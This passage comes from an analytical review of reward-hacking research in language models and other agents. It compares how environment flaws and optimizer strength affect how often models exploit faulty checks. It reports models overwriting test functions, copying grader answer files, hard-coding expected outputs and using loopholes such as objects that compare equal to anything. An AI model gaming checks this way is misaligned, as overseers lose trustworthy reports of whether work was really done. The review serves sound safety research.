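The lowest rates are also uncertain. They all match whole-number counts out of 640 stories. If that was the sample size, "Tuesday" appeared in one story, and its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.004% to 0.9%.

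Prime Intellect's result is good evidence that finding exploits does not require a strong optimizer. A one-billion-parameter model picked up arbitrary words that it had used in fewer than one story in 200, and a run of this kind costs less than a dollar. But the data don't cover exploits rare enough to support Prime Intellect's broader conclusion that rarity only slows an exploit's spread and never prevents it. An exploit with a starting rate of one in a million would have a 1.3% chance of appearing even once among the 12,800 attempts in a run of this length.

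### Predicting which exploit spreads first

An exploit's starting rate predicts more when combined with how reliably the exploit earns its reward. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, while a second language model judged whether each answer matched the reference. Such judges have flaws that nobody planted. Some accept a lone opening brace as a correct answer, or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them.

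Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses fell into any of the 14 exploit patterns that the researchers tracked, so they planted the patterns in the model's behavior rather than planting a flaw in the judge. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on its own correct answers, with examples of each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of them. They then measured how often the model produced each pattern and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 responses in each training step to get *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step.

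Exploits took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first to spread was the one with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted the first exploit to spread in six of the 12, and the model's production rate alone predicted it in fewer. The researchers then planted only two patterns at a time, one that the model produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. Before each of these six runs, they recorded a prediction based on exposure, and all six predictions were correct.

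In the main runs, no exploit took hold if its exposure was below about two rewarded examples per step. Above that level, doubling the exposure roughly halved the time to onset, because each exploit needed a similar number of rewarded examples (234 to 804) to reach onset. The time to onset depended on exposure much more strongly than in the replicator equation, where the dependence is logarithmic, though "onset" here means a rise of five percentage points, which is well short of half.

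Exposure predicted later results less well. In four of the two-pattern runs, the more common pattern spread first even though the judge accepted it less often. In three of those runs, the pattern that the judge accepted more often had replaced it by step 300. A high starting rate gives an exploit an early lead, but once that exploit appears in most responses, another that earns more reward can still overtake it if the model occasionally produces it.

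These runs also suggest that an exploit can be too rare for training to reinforce in practice. When Lyu and colleagues skipped the planting step and trained against a judge with known weaknesses, the exploit patterns appeared in five of 76,800 responses and never became common.

### Competition from the intended task

Prime Intellect's second set of experiments kept the exploit fixed and varied the reward for the intended task. The hidden word was now "silver". The prompts asked for short pieces of writing that followed explicit rules, such as using no commas or starting every sentence with a different letter. Versions of the task differed in how those rules counted towards the visible score.

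| How the visible task was scored | Visible score during training | Steps until "silver" reached half |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule must pass | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule must pass | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

The word spread fastest when the model could not do the visible task and slowest when it could still improve at it, as Prime Intellect's account predicts. If exploit density alone determined the speed, the time would be the same in every row, because the flaw, the model and, according to the company, the prompts were identical. The rows differed in how much the word raised the score compared with other ways of raising it, which is the quantity Δ in the growth equation.

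The ordering may be partly noise. Prime Intellect gives one number for each version. The two versions with room for improvement differ by 19 steps, while the slower of the two mastered versions is only seven steps from the nearer of them.

Telling the model in the prompt not to write about metals also made "silver" take off earlier, at step 41 instead of step 64. In a three-billion-parameter model, the same instruction moved the takeoff from step 66 to step 53. Prime Intellect suspects that mentioning metals, even to prohibit them, made related words more likely. If so, the instruction raised the exploit's starting rate.

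#### Capping the reward for honest work

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) tested competition more directly. They trained Phi-4-mini (about four billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B on medium and hard programming problems. A correct program earned most of the reward, but the model's code could also overwrite the function that ran the tests.

Both models went through three phases, which recurred with five different random seeds:

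1. For about ten steps, many attempts rewrote the tests and failed anyway, because the new tests contained checks that the model's own program could not pass.
2. The models then mostly went back to solving the problems, with little success.
3. After about 25 steps they returned to rewriting the tests, now replacing the checks with print statements that could not fail. This version soon dominated.

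By the end of training, Phi-4-mini exploited 99.9% of the test problems when it had access to the tests. Without access, it solved 1.2% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for a copy trained without the loophole.

Attempts to cheat were common from the beginning, but most earned nothing, so training made them rarer in the first phase. A starting rate should therefore count only successful exploits.

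Wu and Tang suspected that the exploit returned because honest attempts earned so little reward. To check, they capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update, lowering the cap from 50 to 10 out of 256 attempts per step. With each reduction, the second phase became shorter and exploiting returned sooner in both models. They kept the problems, the loophole and the starting models the same. However, the cap both removes reward that competes with the exploit and slows the model's progress at programming, and either effect would give exploiting a relative advantage.

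Making the problems easier gave mixed results. Phi-4-mini kept solving easy and medium problems honestly and never returned to the exploit. Llama 3.2 3B, which solved fewer of them, still returned to it.

#### Exploits that add to a good answer and exploits that replace it

Lyu and colleagues also found that difficulty mattered, but their results seem to conflict with Prime Intellect's on easy tasks. They ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the model. An exploit took hold on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. Prime Intellect found that "silver" spread quickly when the model had already mastered the visible task.

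The difference probably comes from how the exploits earn reward. The secret word adds a bonus to an answer that can also be good, so it still raises the reward when every answer already gets full marks. A lone brace replaces the answer, so it helps only if judges accept it more often than the average response. On the easy problems, the more vulnerable judges accepted 61% to 67% of responses early in training, so a brace that a judge accepts 63% of the time earns about the average reward and training should not favour it. On the hard problems, they accepted only 19% to 23%, so the same brace earns well above the average. GRPO adds to this effect by giving extra weight to rare successes, which made each accepted exploit count about 2.6 times as much on the hard problems as on the easy ones.

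An intended task can also help a model learn an exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted preferences in an AI judge, which gave a bonus for features such as particular words or self-praise. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on each combination of four such preferences and two kinds of task, and the model learned to exploit the judge in six of the eight combinations.

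Exploiting began at very different times in the six runs. In three, the rewarded feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones during the first 60 steps, and exploiting began between steps 68 and 116. In two others, the odds of finding the feature in a good answer were little more than half the odds in a bad one, and exploiting began only around steps 460 to 480. The sixth was in between on both measures. Plausibly, training a model to do the task well also reinforces whatever accompanies good work. Six runs are too few to establish this, but within each kind of task, exploiting began earlier when the feature was more strongly associated with good answers. Wang and colleagues think the two preferences that never spread were too rare in the model's answers.

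Difficulty can affect how often models exploit even without training. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* planted exploits in three puzzles and made the puzzles harder in stages, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle or adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi. Most of the models exploited more often as the difficulty rose. The models weren't being trained, so competition between rewards during training can't explain the rise. They must have been reacting to the difficulty within a single game. A hard task can therefore raise an exploit's starting rate as well as its relative reward.

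### Exploits that models barely learned

Some planted exploits hardly spread. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. The easiest needed only a particular string in a comment. One of the hardest required altering the test inputs from which the checker later calculated the right answers. Every problem description contained a disguised hint, such as a log or an error message, from which a model could in principle deduce the exploit.

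EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems. It tried many variations, including giving the models several attempts per problem with feedback and changing the mixture of exploits. The models learned to exploit very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for exploits. In one run, the measure of exploiting rose about five times more slowly than the reward, and many of the programs counted as exploits were genuine attempts at a solution with bugs that the tests had missed.

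These models were much larger than Prime Intellect's, and a follow-up suggests that lack of ability was not the main obstacle. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35% of the problems. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25%, but Qwen exploited less than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models tend not to generalize exploiting from one problem to another.

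A peculiarity of Qwen 3 can't be the whole explanation, because Wu and Tang also trained Qwen 3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and these ended up overwriting the tests on 79% and 75% of problems. A variety of flaws doesn't always prevent exploiting either. In a forum post, Yudelson and Ivanov report that GPT-OSS 120B and another large model, Kimi K2.5, reliably learned to exploit a diverse set of programming environments. The result may depend on the combination of the model and the variety of flaws, because a success with one of 26 tricks helps on other problems only if the model generalises from it.

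#### Estimating starting rates that are too low to observe

The two-pattern experiments show that measured starting rates can help predict which exploit will spread. In later work, EleutherAI tried to estimate rates too low to measure by ordinary sampling. It fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS 20B on exploits and used that copy to produce the first few words of reasoning that tended to lead to an exploit. It then had GPT-OSS 20B continue from those words and counted the exploits, giving each less weight the less likely GPT-OSS 20B was to have written the opening words unaided.

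Early in training, when exploits were rare, the method's estimates were generally too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Near the start, for example, it estimated an exploit rate of about three in a billion, while direct sampling found about three in 10,000. The estimates became roughly accurate only once exploits were common enough to count directly, so the method can't certify that a training run is safe.

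The trend in the estimates was more useful. Over the first few checkpoints, it correctly separated the six cases in which exploiting later exceeded 10% from the ten in which it did not. But eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated data, which made them easy to tell apart. Models also learned the exploits by imitating examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so the test gives little evidence about whether the trend can predict what an ordinary training run will find.

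EleutherAI attributes the low estimates to the method, which looked for exploits that follow from reasoning about exploits, whereas most early exploits arose without it. At one early checkpoint, the reasoning behind 62.5% of the 56 observed exploits contained no words such as "cheat" or "bypass". In those cases, the model was writing a normal program and triggered the flaw by accident. Later in training, only 17% of exploits were like this. This matters more for weak optimizers because an exploit can have a starting rate above zero without any search for loopholes, and reinforcement can then make it more frequent.

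### How earlier training changes the starting point

Most language models learn from worked examples before reinforcement learning, and those examples can contain exploits. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) measured the effects with an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model could edit both the problem file and the test file, so it could pass by changing the target or by making the test always succeed.

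They first trained eight models by reinforcement learning alone, and only two learned to exploit the game. The other six improved at the arithmetic, even though the same loophole was available to them.

The researchers then collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it sometimes did when it couldn't find an answer. About 1.2% of the kept solutions, or fewer than 200, were cheats. A model that cheated at exactly this rate would do so about as often as Prime Intellect's model wrote "midnight".

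After fine-tuning on these solutions, the models still almost never cheated. Once reinforcement learning began, exploiting rose sharply in several of them within about 100 steps, and in Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B it peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the process with Qwen 2.5 7B, exploiting stayed near zero, and the model went on to solve about 78% of the problems. Both runs used the same game and reinforcement learning, so the comparison isolates the effect of the cheating examples.

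A further test varied the proportion of cheating examples within a fixed total of 2,000. All three small models tested began exploiting later at 5% than at 10% or 20%. In Llama 3.2 3B, the exploit rate reached about 80% at every proportion. This fits the growth equation, in which a lower starting rate delays an exploit without changing its final rate. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the exploit rate levelled off at 19% with 5% cheating examples and at 45% or more with the higher proportions. This looks more like basins of attraction, where the starting point also affects the final outcome.

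The examples may also have determined which exploit the model adopted. The fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B almost always disabled the test, while Qwen 2.5 3B, which found an exploit through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target. Because these are different models, the examples may not be the only cause.

Llama 3.1 8B was trained with the same 1.2% share of cheating examples, but its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout. Khalifa and colleagues suggest that its earlier training may be responsible, but they did not test this.

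These results are mixed evidence for the strong conclusion that the environment matters more than the optimizer. Changing the model's prior knowledge, which is part of the optimizer, raised exploitation from almost no attempts to most attempts in the same environment. But the cheating examples survived filtering only because the researchers used the same flawed test, so the optimizer's tendency to exploit came partly from a flaw in an earlier environment.

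### Natural exploits may behave differently

The flawed-environment argument most needs to establish that real environments contain exploits within a model's reach. Experiments with planted exploits can't establish this, because the researchers supply the exploit themselves. They show what happens to an exploit with a given starting rate and reward, but not how many natural exploits have such rates. The experiment by Lyu and colleagues comes closest to a natural case because its judges' flaws were real, but the model had to learn the exploits from planted examples before any of them spread.

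Most of these exploits also either work completely or not at all. The results therefore support the claim that reinforcement amplifies rare successes, but do not test whether a series of small improvements would lead a model to a complicated exploit.

Many planted exploits have the further advantage of working on every problem. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the effect of this in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a network with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. This setup is small enough to calculate the probability of every possible answer. The checker accepted one wrong answer per problem, which was the same for all problems in some versions and different for each problem in others.

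Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the answers that passed. Training reduced this to 2.5% when each problem had its own wrong answer. When all the problems shared one wrong answer, the average rose to 16%, although individual runs ended anywhere from 2% to 56%. The contrast was much larger with GRPO, where the share of the shared wrong answer rose by 66 percentage points. Whether the share of wrong answers rose or fell sometimes depended on the size of the training steps, but a shared wrong answer did better than separate ones at every step size that allowed training to work.

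All the problems train the same parameters, so training on a problem that accepts a given wrong answer makes that answer more likely on every problem, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the network, the difference between shared and separate wrong answers disappeared.

A planted flaw such as a secret word or a writable test works on every problem, but the gaps in a natural test suite usually differ from one problem to the next. Li and colleagues suggest that this may be why exploiting grew in *Countdown-Code* but not in Zhang's experiment with naturally leaky tests, though they have not checked this on full-sized language models. The explanation would also fit EleutherAI's difficulty in getting 26 separate exploits to spread. However, natural flaws can also be general, as when a judge accepts a lone brace on most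 problems.

Researchers tend to choose set-ups in which they expect exploits to spread. Lyu and colleagues decided against training with one newer judge because it accepted almost none of their patterns. EleutherAI failed to get Qwen 3 to exploit its problems, so it switched to GPT-OSS, which did so more readily. These choices make sense for studying how exploiting develops, but they make the success rate of planted exploits a poor estimate of how often natural ones would spread.

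## Experiments that change the environment or the optimizer

If the environment matters more than the optimizer, the same optimizer should exploit at very different rates in clean and flawed versions of a task, and different optimizers should exploit at fairly similar rates in any one version. Experiments with planted exploits only partly test these predictions, because they mostly track how a single behaviour spreads. Other experiments change only the environment or only the optimizer.

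### One controller in five versions of Doom

The small controller from *World Models* provides a simple test of the first prediction. Ha and Schmidhuber trained it in five versions of their imitation game that differed only in a setting called *temperature*. The controller always had 1,088 parameters and was trained with the same evolutionary algorithm. At each step, the network that generates the game predicts several possible continuations, gives each a probability and draws one at random. At a low temperature, it almost always draws the most likely one, and raising the temperature makes unlikely ones more common.

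The table gives the average number of time steps the controller survived, out of a maximum of 2,100.

| Temperature in training | Score in the imitation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controller survived almost as long as possible in the imitation but did no better in the real game than random movement, which scores 210. At a temperature of 1.15, it did better in the real game than in the imitation and passed the 750 steps that count as solving the level.

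At a temperature of 0.1, the network never samples continuations in which fireballs form, so the monsters do not fire, whatever the controller does. Nearly every way of moving earns a near-perfect score. Exploit density is close to 100%, so the controller can reach an exploit without a search or a reward gradient. It also has nothing to dodge, so it cannot learn the intended task. This is an extreme case of the environment determining the outcome, but it offers little evidence about how a weak search finds an exploit it could have missed.

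Temperature is an imperfect stand-in for the density of flaws, because changing it leaves the network and its errors the same. A higher temperature makes the errors less dependable, so a trick for suppressing fireballs works less often. It also makes the game harder, because fireballs move less predictably and the controller sometimes dies for no visible reason. The fall in the imitation score therefore reflects both fewer working exploits and a harder game. Practice on the harder game may also have improved the controller's dodging. Ha and Schmidhuber give one result per temperature, so it is unclear how much a second training run would have differed.

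### Hardened tasks, hidden files and closed loopholes

The hardening experiment in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* is closer to current practice. It tested 13 language models on jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Hardening cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% and left task success almost unchanged. According to the paper, the original version copied the way public benchmarks commonly arrange their files and graders, and was not deliberately weak.

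In one task, the agent had to find certain identifiers in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. OpenAI's o3 listed the task's directory instead, found a file of precomputed answers meant for the grader, and copied them in two calls. When the researchers removed that file, o3 searched the log as intended.

The benchmark also measured each form of hardening alone. Stricter boundaries around the evaluation lowered the exploit rate from 6.5% to 3.8%, reduced file access lowered it to 4.1%, checks on intermediate steps to 4.4%, and randomised intermediate outputs to 5.2%. The four reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, but all the measures together lowered the rate by only 5.7, so the measures must have stopped some of the same exploits.

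Some of the reduction follows from how the benchmark counts exploits. Reading the grader's files is an exploit by definition, so removing those files rules it out. Removing them is a legitimate way to make a task safer, but it doesn't show whether a more capable agent would find another exploit. The paper predicts that hardening will bring diminishing returns as models improve.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* made an exploit harder to reach without removing it. The researchers placed the answer to a Wordle game in a file. At the easiest level, the instructions gave the file's location. At the next level, the file was among decoys in the model's home directory, and at higher levels it was deeper in a more crowded file system. At the hardest level, the file was encrypted and the key was in another directory. Five models each made 30 attempts at every level.

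Two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5, stopped opening the file as soon as the instructions no longer gave its location. The other three models' exploit rates declined more gradually. The easiest level may measure something different from the rest, because a model could reasonably take an instruction that names a file as permission to open it.

Another way to hold the optimizer fixed is to copy a partly trained model and continue its training in different environments. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) did this with a 14-billion-parameter model that was learning to program. The tests of its programs had three loopholes. A program could return an object that registered as equal to any correct answer, exit before the tests finished, or add a configuration file that interfered with the testing software.

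After 180 training steps, the model exploited the tests in about 40% of its attempts. Beigi and colleagues then made three copies of the model and closed a different two of the three loopholes for each. After 60 more steps, the copies used their remaining loophole in 61%, 54% and 49% of attempts, compared with a plateau of about 65% when all three loopholes were open. Closing two of the three loopholes therefore did little to reduce exploitation, because training moved the model to the remaining one.

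This fits the argument about the number of flaws, since one surviving flaw was enough. It also shows why the exploit rate need not fall in proportion to the flaws removed. Flattening one exploit peak in the landscape of 100 positions removed a fixed share of the starting points that led to exploits, but a model that has already learned to exploit one flaw may start close to the others.

### Larger networks and longer training

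*Reward hacking* had appeared in many settings but nobody had studied it systematically, according to *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. To study it, the paper introduced nine flawed proxy rewards for simulations of road traffic, epidemic policy and insulin treatment, and for the Atari game Riverraid. It varied four aspects of optimizer strength: network size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the accuracy of its observations. The largest networks had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

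In one traffic simulation, cars join a motorway from a side road, and a trained network controls some of them. The designers wanted to reduce the average journey time, but the proxy rewarded the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the side road. Suppose 20 cars would each travel at 27 metres per second if they all merged. If one stops and the other 19 speed up to 30, the average speed rises to 28.5, even though the stopped car never arrives.

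In five of the nine settings, the true reward fell as networks grew, and in four of those the fall was sudden. Networks below a certain size behaved acceptably, and larger ones adopted a different strategy. In the other four settings, the proxy was also wrong, but larger networks did not exploit it. One of these proxies rewarded a Riverraid plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, although the real aim was a high game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the game score.

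These results suggest that both the environment and the optimizer matter. The same range of network sizes produced a decline under some proxies but not others. Under the harmful proxies, the weaker networks often avoided the problem, which is the opposite of what one would expect if weak optimizers always fell into the nearest exploit. In the traffic example, the trusted reference was even a policy with a single hidden layer of four units.

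The effect of a stronger optimizer can also depend on how it is made stronger. Another Riverraid proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. Under this proxy, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but longer training eventually did.

At least two of the five declines don't involve loopholes in the usual sense. In the insulin simulation, larger networks reduced the patient's medical risk by giving more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was the cost of treatment. In the epidemic simulation, they imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both infections and average restrictions low but ignored the political consequences. In both cases, the designers had left something out of the reward, but the networks still did most of what anyone would want. The traffic cases are better evidence about exploits.

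### Results from 2026 that disagree

Results from later experiments with language models differ on the effect of optimizer strength. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports the gap mentioned in the first section, 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two models share an architecture and their initial training on text, but V3 then learned mainly from worked examples and R1-Zero from reinforcement learning. The gap was similar in all four families of tasks, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The paper still treats the comparison as observational because other parts of the training also differed.

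The same pattern appears within other companies' model lineups. OpenAI's GPT-4o used exploits in 0.9% of runs, while its reasoning models, which rely more on reinforcement learning, did so in 6.8% to 11.8%. These comparisons agree, but they have the same weakness as the DeepSeek comparison.

Beigi and colleagues trained models of different sizes in the same flawed programming environment. By the end of training, the model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the tests in 8% of attempts, the one with 7 billion in 48% and the one with 14 billion in 65%. They describe this pattern as threshold-like, but three sizes are too few to locate a threshold. The 14-billion model was also instruction-tuned, while the 7-billion model appears not to have been, so the increase between them may not be due to size alone.

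The threshold also cannot be general. Prime Intellect's one-billion-parameter model learned to insert secret words, and Moya and colleagues' model, half that size, learned to copy misleading hints. Those exploits needed only a word or a copied number, while the tricks in the programming environment required knowledge of how Python compares objects or how its testing software loads files. A small model may almost never have produced those tricks before training, so reinforcement would have had very little to amplify. If so, size matters because it changes how often a model produces an exploit before training, and how much it matters depends on the exploit.

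Stronger models exploited less in a study that measured exploiting differently. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build 30 complete programs, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but hidden tests checked the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might check that it can join two tables, and a hidden one might check that it can join, group and filter in a single query. The study measured reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

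Almost every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but models with higher scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had smaller gaps. Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits. More often, the parts of a program worked separately but failed together. Such a program is still wrong despite passing the visible tests, like the faulty patches in program repair. But the gap shrinks whenever a model gets better at the real task, even if its ability to find loopholes stays the same.

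By contrast, the gap persisted when the agents had more attempts, and in several settings it grew. In an earlier study that *SpecBench* includes as an appendix, agents edited GPU code to make it run faster in isolation, while the real aim was to speed up the training of whole models. The gap between the success rates on these two measures rose from 26.4 percentage points after ten steps to 57.8 after a hundred.

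In one case from the main study, OpenAI's Codex agent had to build a C compiler. It produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, it wrote a 2,900-line table of the correct outputs for the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, so it chose the table.

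A more knowledgeable model and a longer search are both stronger optimizers by the definition used here, but they can have opposite effects. More knowledge makes it possible to find the intended solution, and also some exploits. A longer search selects more strongly for the visible score, so it favours an exploit whenever the exploit scores higher than the best honest attempt. Both results were possible in the landscape of 100 positions.

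### Ability to find exploits and disposition to use them

For a simple optimizer, finding an exploit and using it are the same thing. The evolutionary search that trained the Doom controller, for example, kept whatever scored best. A trained language model may recognise an exploit and leave it alone, so its exploit rate depends on its disposition to use exploits as well as its ability to find them, and optimizer strength is mostly a matter of ability.

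Models can differ greatly in disposition. The AI security company Gray Swan compared how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, published in December 2026. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports cheating rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

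On the same scenarios, the highest exploit rate among the models was nearly 80 times the lowest. This contradicts the prediction that different optimizers exploit at similar rates in the same environment. But it isn't evidence that stronger optimizers exploit more, because some of the newest models from two leading developers had the lowest rates. Those models are unlikely to have missed loopholes that Gemini 3.8 Flash could find.

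Part of the difference may come from earlier environments. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat during training, because a check can reward them even when they have not done the work. If two models differ because one trained on checks that were easier to cheat, the tracker treats a difference that came from their environments as a difference between optimizers. The cheating examples in *Countdown-Code* had a similar history.

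*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also shows that older models with similar competence can exploit at different rates. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of tasks and o3 completed 87.9%, but in the standard version Opus used no exploits, while o3 used them in 11.8% of runs. When the researchers made the honest work harder and left the exploits unchanged, Opus exploited in 1.2% of runs. That increase is not statistically reliable on its own, but the rate rose in all 13 models.

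Instructions can change a model's disposition without changing its ability. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, telling models to follow the rules lowered the exploit rate, and forbidding exploits lowered it further, though not to zero. Raising the stakes had little effect, even when models were told they would be replaced if they lost. In one game, Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed a bug that filled in missing letters from the secret word. It reasoned that using the bug would break the rules, then looked for where the program stored the word.

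Beigi and colleagues tried to measure ability separately. They showed each model programs that passed the flawed tests without solving the problem. For each program, they asked whether it was correct, whether limited tests would accept it, and how it might pass while failing the task. A model's score was the share of programs for which it answered all three questions well. Instruction tuning raised Llama 3 8B's score from 65% to 82%, but the tuned model exploited the tests in 48% of attempts, within the 45% to 50% range of untuned models of similar size.

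The contrast was sharper when they switched their partly trained 14-billion-parameter model to complete tests. Its exploit rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its score on the questions stayed at about 73%. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and the exploit rate reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps in the original run.

Beigi and colleagues take the quick return as a sign that the model still knew the exploits. The remaining 3% might be enough to explain it, since many planted exploits that eventually spread started at lower rates. The questions also show the model a finished exploit, which is easier to recognise than to invent. A better test of ability would tell the model to find an exploit and count how often it succeeds. EleutherAI ran this kind of test on Qwen 3 32B, which exploited far more often when told to look for exploits.

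### Why the effects cannot be ranked

It is hard to tell from these numbers whether hardening, model size or reinforcement learning made the largest difference, partly because the studies count different things.

| Study | What counts as exploiting |
|---|---|
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Breaking certain rules about files and steps, even if the agent also completes the task |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Triggering a planted flaw, for instance by opening the answer file |
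| Beigi and colleagues | Scoring at least 80% on the flawed tests and under 10% on the complete ones |
| *SpecBench* | The visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate |
| *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* | A fall in the true reward as the optimizer gets stronger |

Detection also differs. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to review transcripts, and it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the reviewer may miss some cases. NIST gives a similar warning about its figures. Its sets of models and numbers of attempts also vary between benchmarks. Clever exploits are probably easier to miss than crude ones, so the reported rates may understate cheating most for the strongest models.

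The size of an effect also depends on how far the researchers moved each variable. No amount of hardening naturally corresponds to going from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Comparing a very leaky environment with a clean one will show a much larger environmental effect than comparing two careful versions. The choice of models matters in the same way.

Even within one study, the effects of the environment and the optimizer can be hard to compare. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, hardening the environment lowered the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points, and the two DeepSeek models differed by 13.3 points, but these figures don't establish that the optimizer matters more. The hardening figure is an average over all the models, including two that never exploited the standard tasks and so had little room to improve. A fair comparison needs the exploit rate of each DeepSeek model with and without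 hardening, and the published results include only two of those four rates.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Original environment | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| Hardened environment | not reported | not reported |

If hardening reduced every model's exploit rate by the average 88%, R1-Zero's rate would fall to 1.7% and V3's to less than 0.1%. R1-Zero's drop of about 12 points would be almost as large as the original difference between the two models, and that difference would shrink to 1.6 points. But the average of 0.8% across 13 equally weighted models is also consistent with R1-Zero still exploiting in 10.4% of runs and all the others having stopped. In that case, hardening would have done little about the strongest exploiter. We would need the missing row to tell these cases apart.

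### A crossed experiment

A *crossed* experiment tests each optimizer in each version of the environment. Researchers could start from one well-checked task and add known flaws in stages, varying their number and how hard they are to reach. The intended task would have to stay the same throughout, since a harder task raises exploit rates by itself. The optimizers could be several sizes of one model family, trained for different lengths of time with different numbers of attempts. Each combination of optimizer and environment would need repeated runs because training outcomes vary by chance.

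To separate ability from disposition, the researchers would test each model twice, once with an instruction to find an exploit and once without. They would use the same definition of exploiting throughout, and they would use checks the model can't access to determine whether it had done the task. They should base the ranges of flaws and optimizers on a survey of what developers use, because widening either range could make that factor look more important.

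Such an experiment would measure the effects of the environment and the optimizer on the same scale, as a test of the strong conclusion requires. Prime Intellect's account predicts that both effects will depend on how much reward the intended task still offers, so a full test would vary task difficulty as a third factor.

Several studies have run parts of this design. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* crossed proxy rewards with network sizes, but its proxies differ in kind, and nobody has placed them on a scale from clean to badly flawed. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* crossed 13 models with two levels of task difficulty. By its published rates, the average model exploited in 4.6% of runs on standard tasks and 9.2% on hard ones, while individual models ranged from zero to 13.9% on the standard tasks. The choice of model mattered more than task difficulty, but the hard tasks made honest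 work harder and did not change the exploits.

Zhao and colleagues varied the visible tests. Adding tests that combined features reduced the gap on a database task from 35 percentage points to 9. On the C compiler task, richer tests widened the gap by 25 points, apparently because the agents struggled to satisfy so many demands at once. The gap barely changed on several other tasks. Better tests therefore help most when a model can find the intended solution and lacks only the reward for doing so. In program repair, php had a much larger test suite than the other programs and a smaller share of wrong patches, but that comparison was between different programs.

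*Hack-Verifiable Environments* comes closest to a full crossing of environments and optimizers. Besides hiding the Wordle answer at six levels, it tested 12 models against four kinds of flaw, which gives 48 exploit rates.

| Kind of flaw | Average exploit rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% | 8% | 50% |
| Readable file with the opponent's instructions | 17.5% | 0% | 60% |
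| Hidden file with the answer | 12.7% | 0% | 56.3% |
| File that can alter what the opponent sees | 3.8% | 0% | 31.4% |

The models' average rates across the four flaws ranged from 8.5% to 28.5%, a narrower spread than the one between kinds of flaw. In an analysis of variance on the 48 rates, the kind of flaw accounts for about 39% of the variation and the model for 14%. The other 47% comes from particular combinations of model and flaw, and from sampling noise. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had the lowest rate for bugs in the code and by far the highest for altering what the opponent sees.

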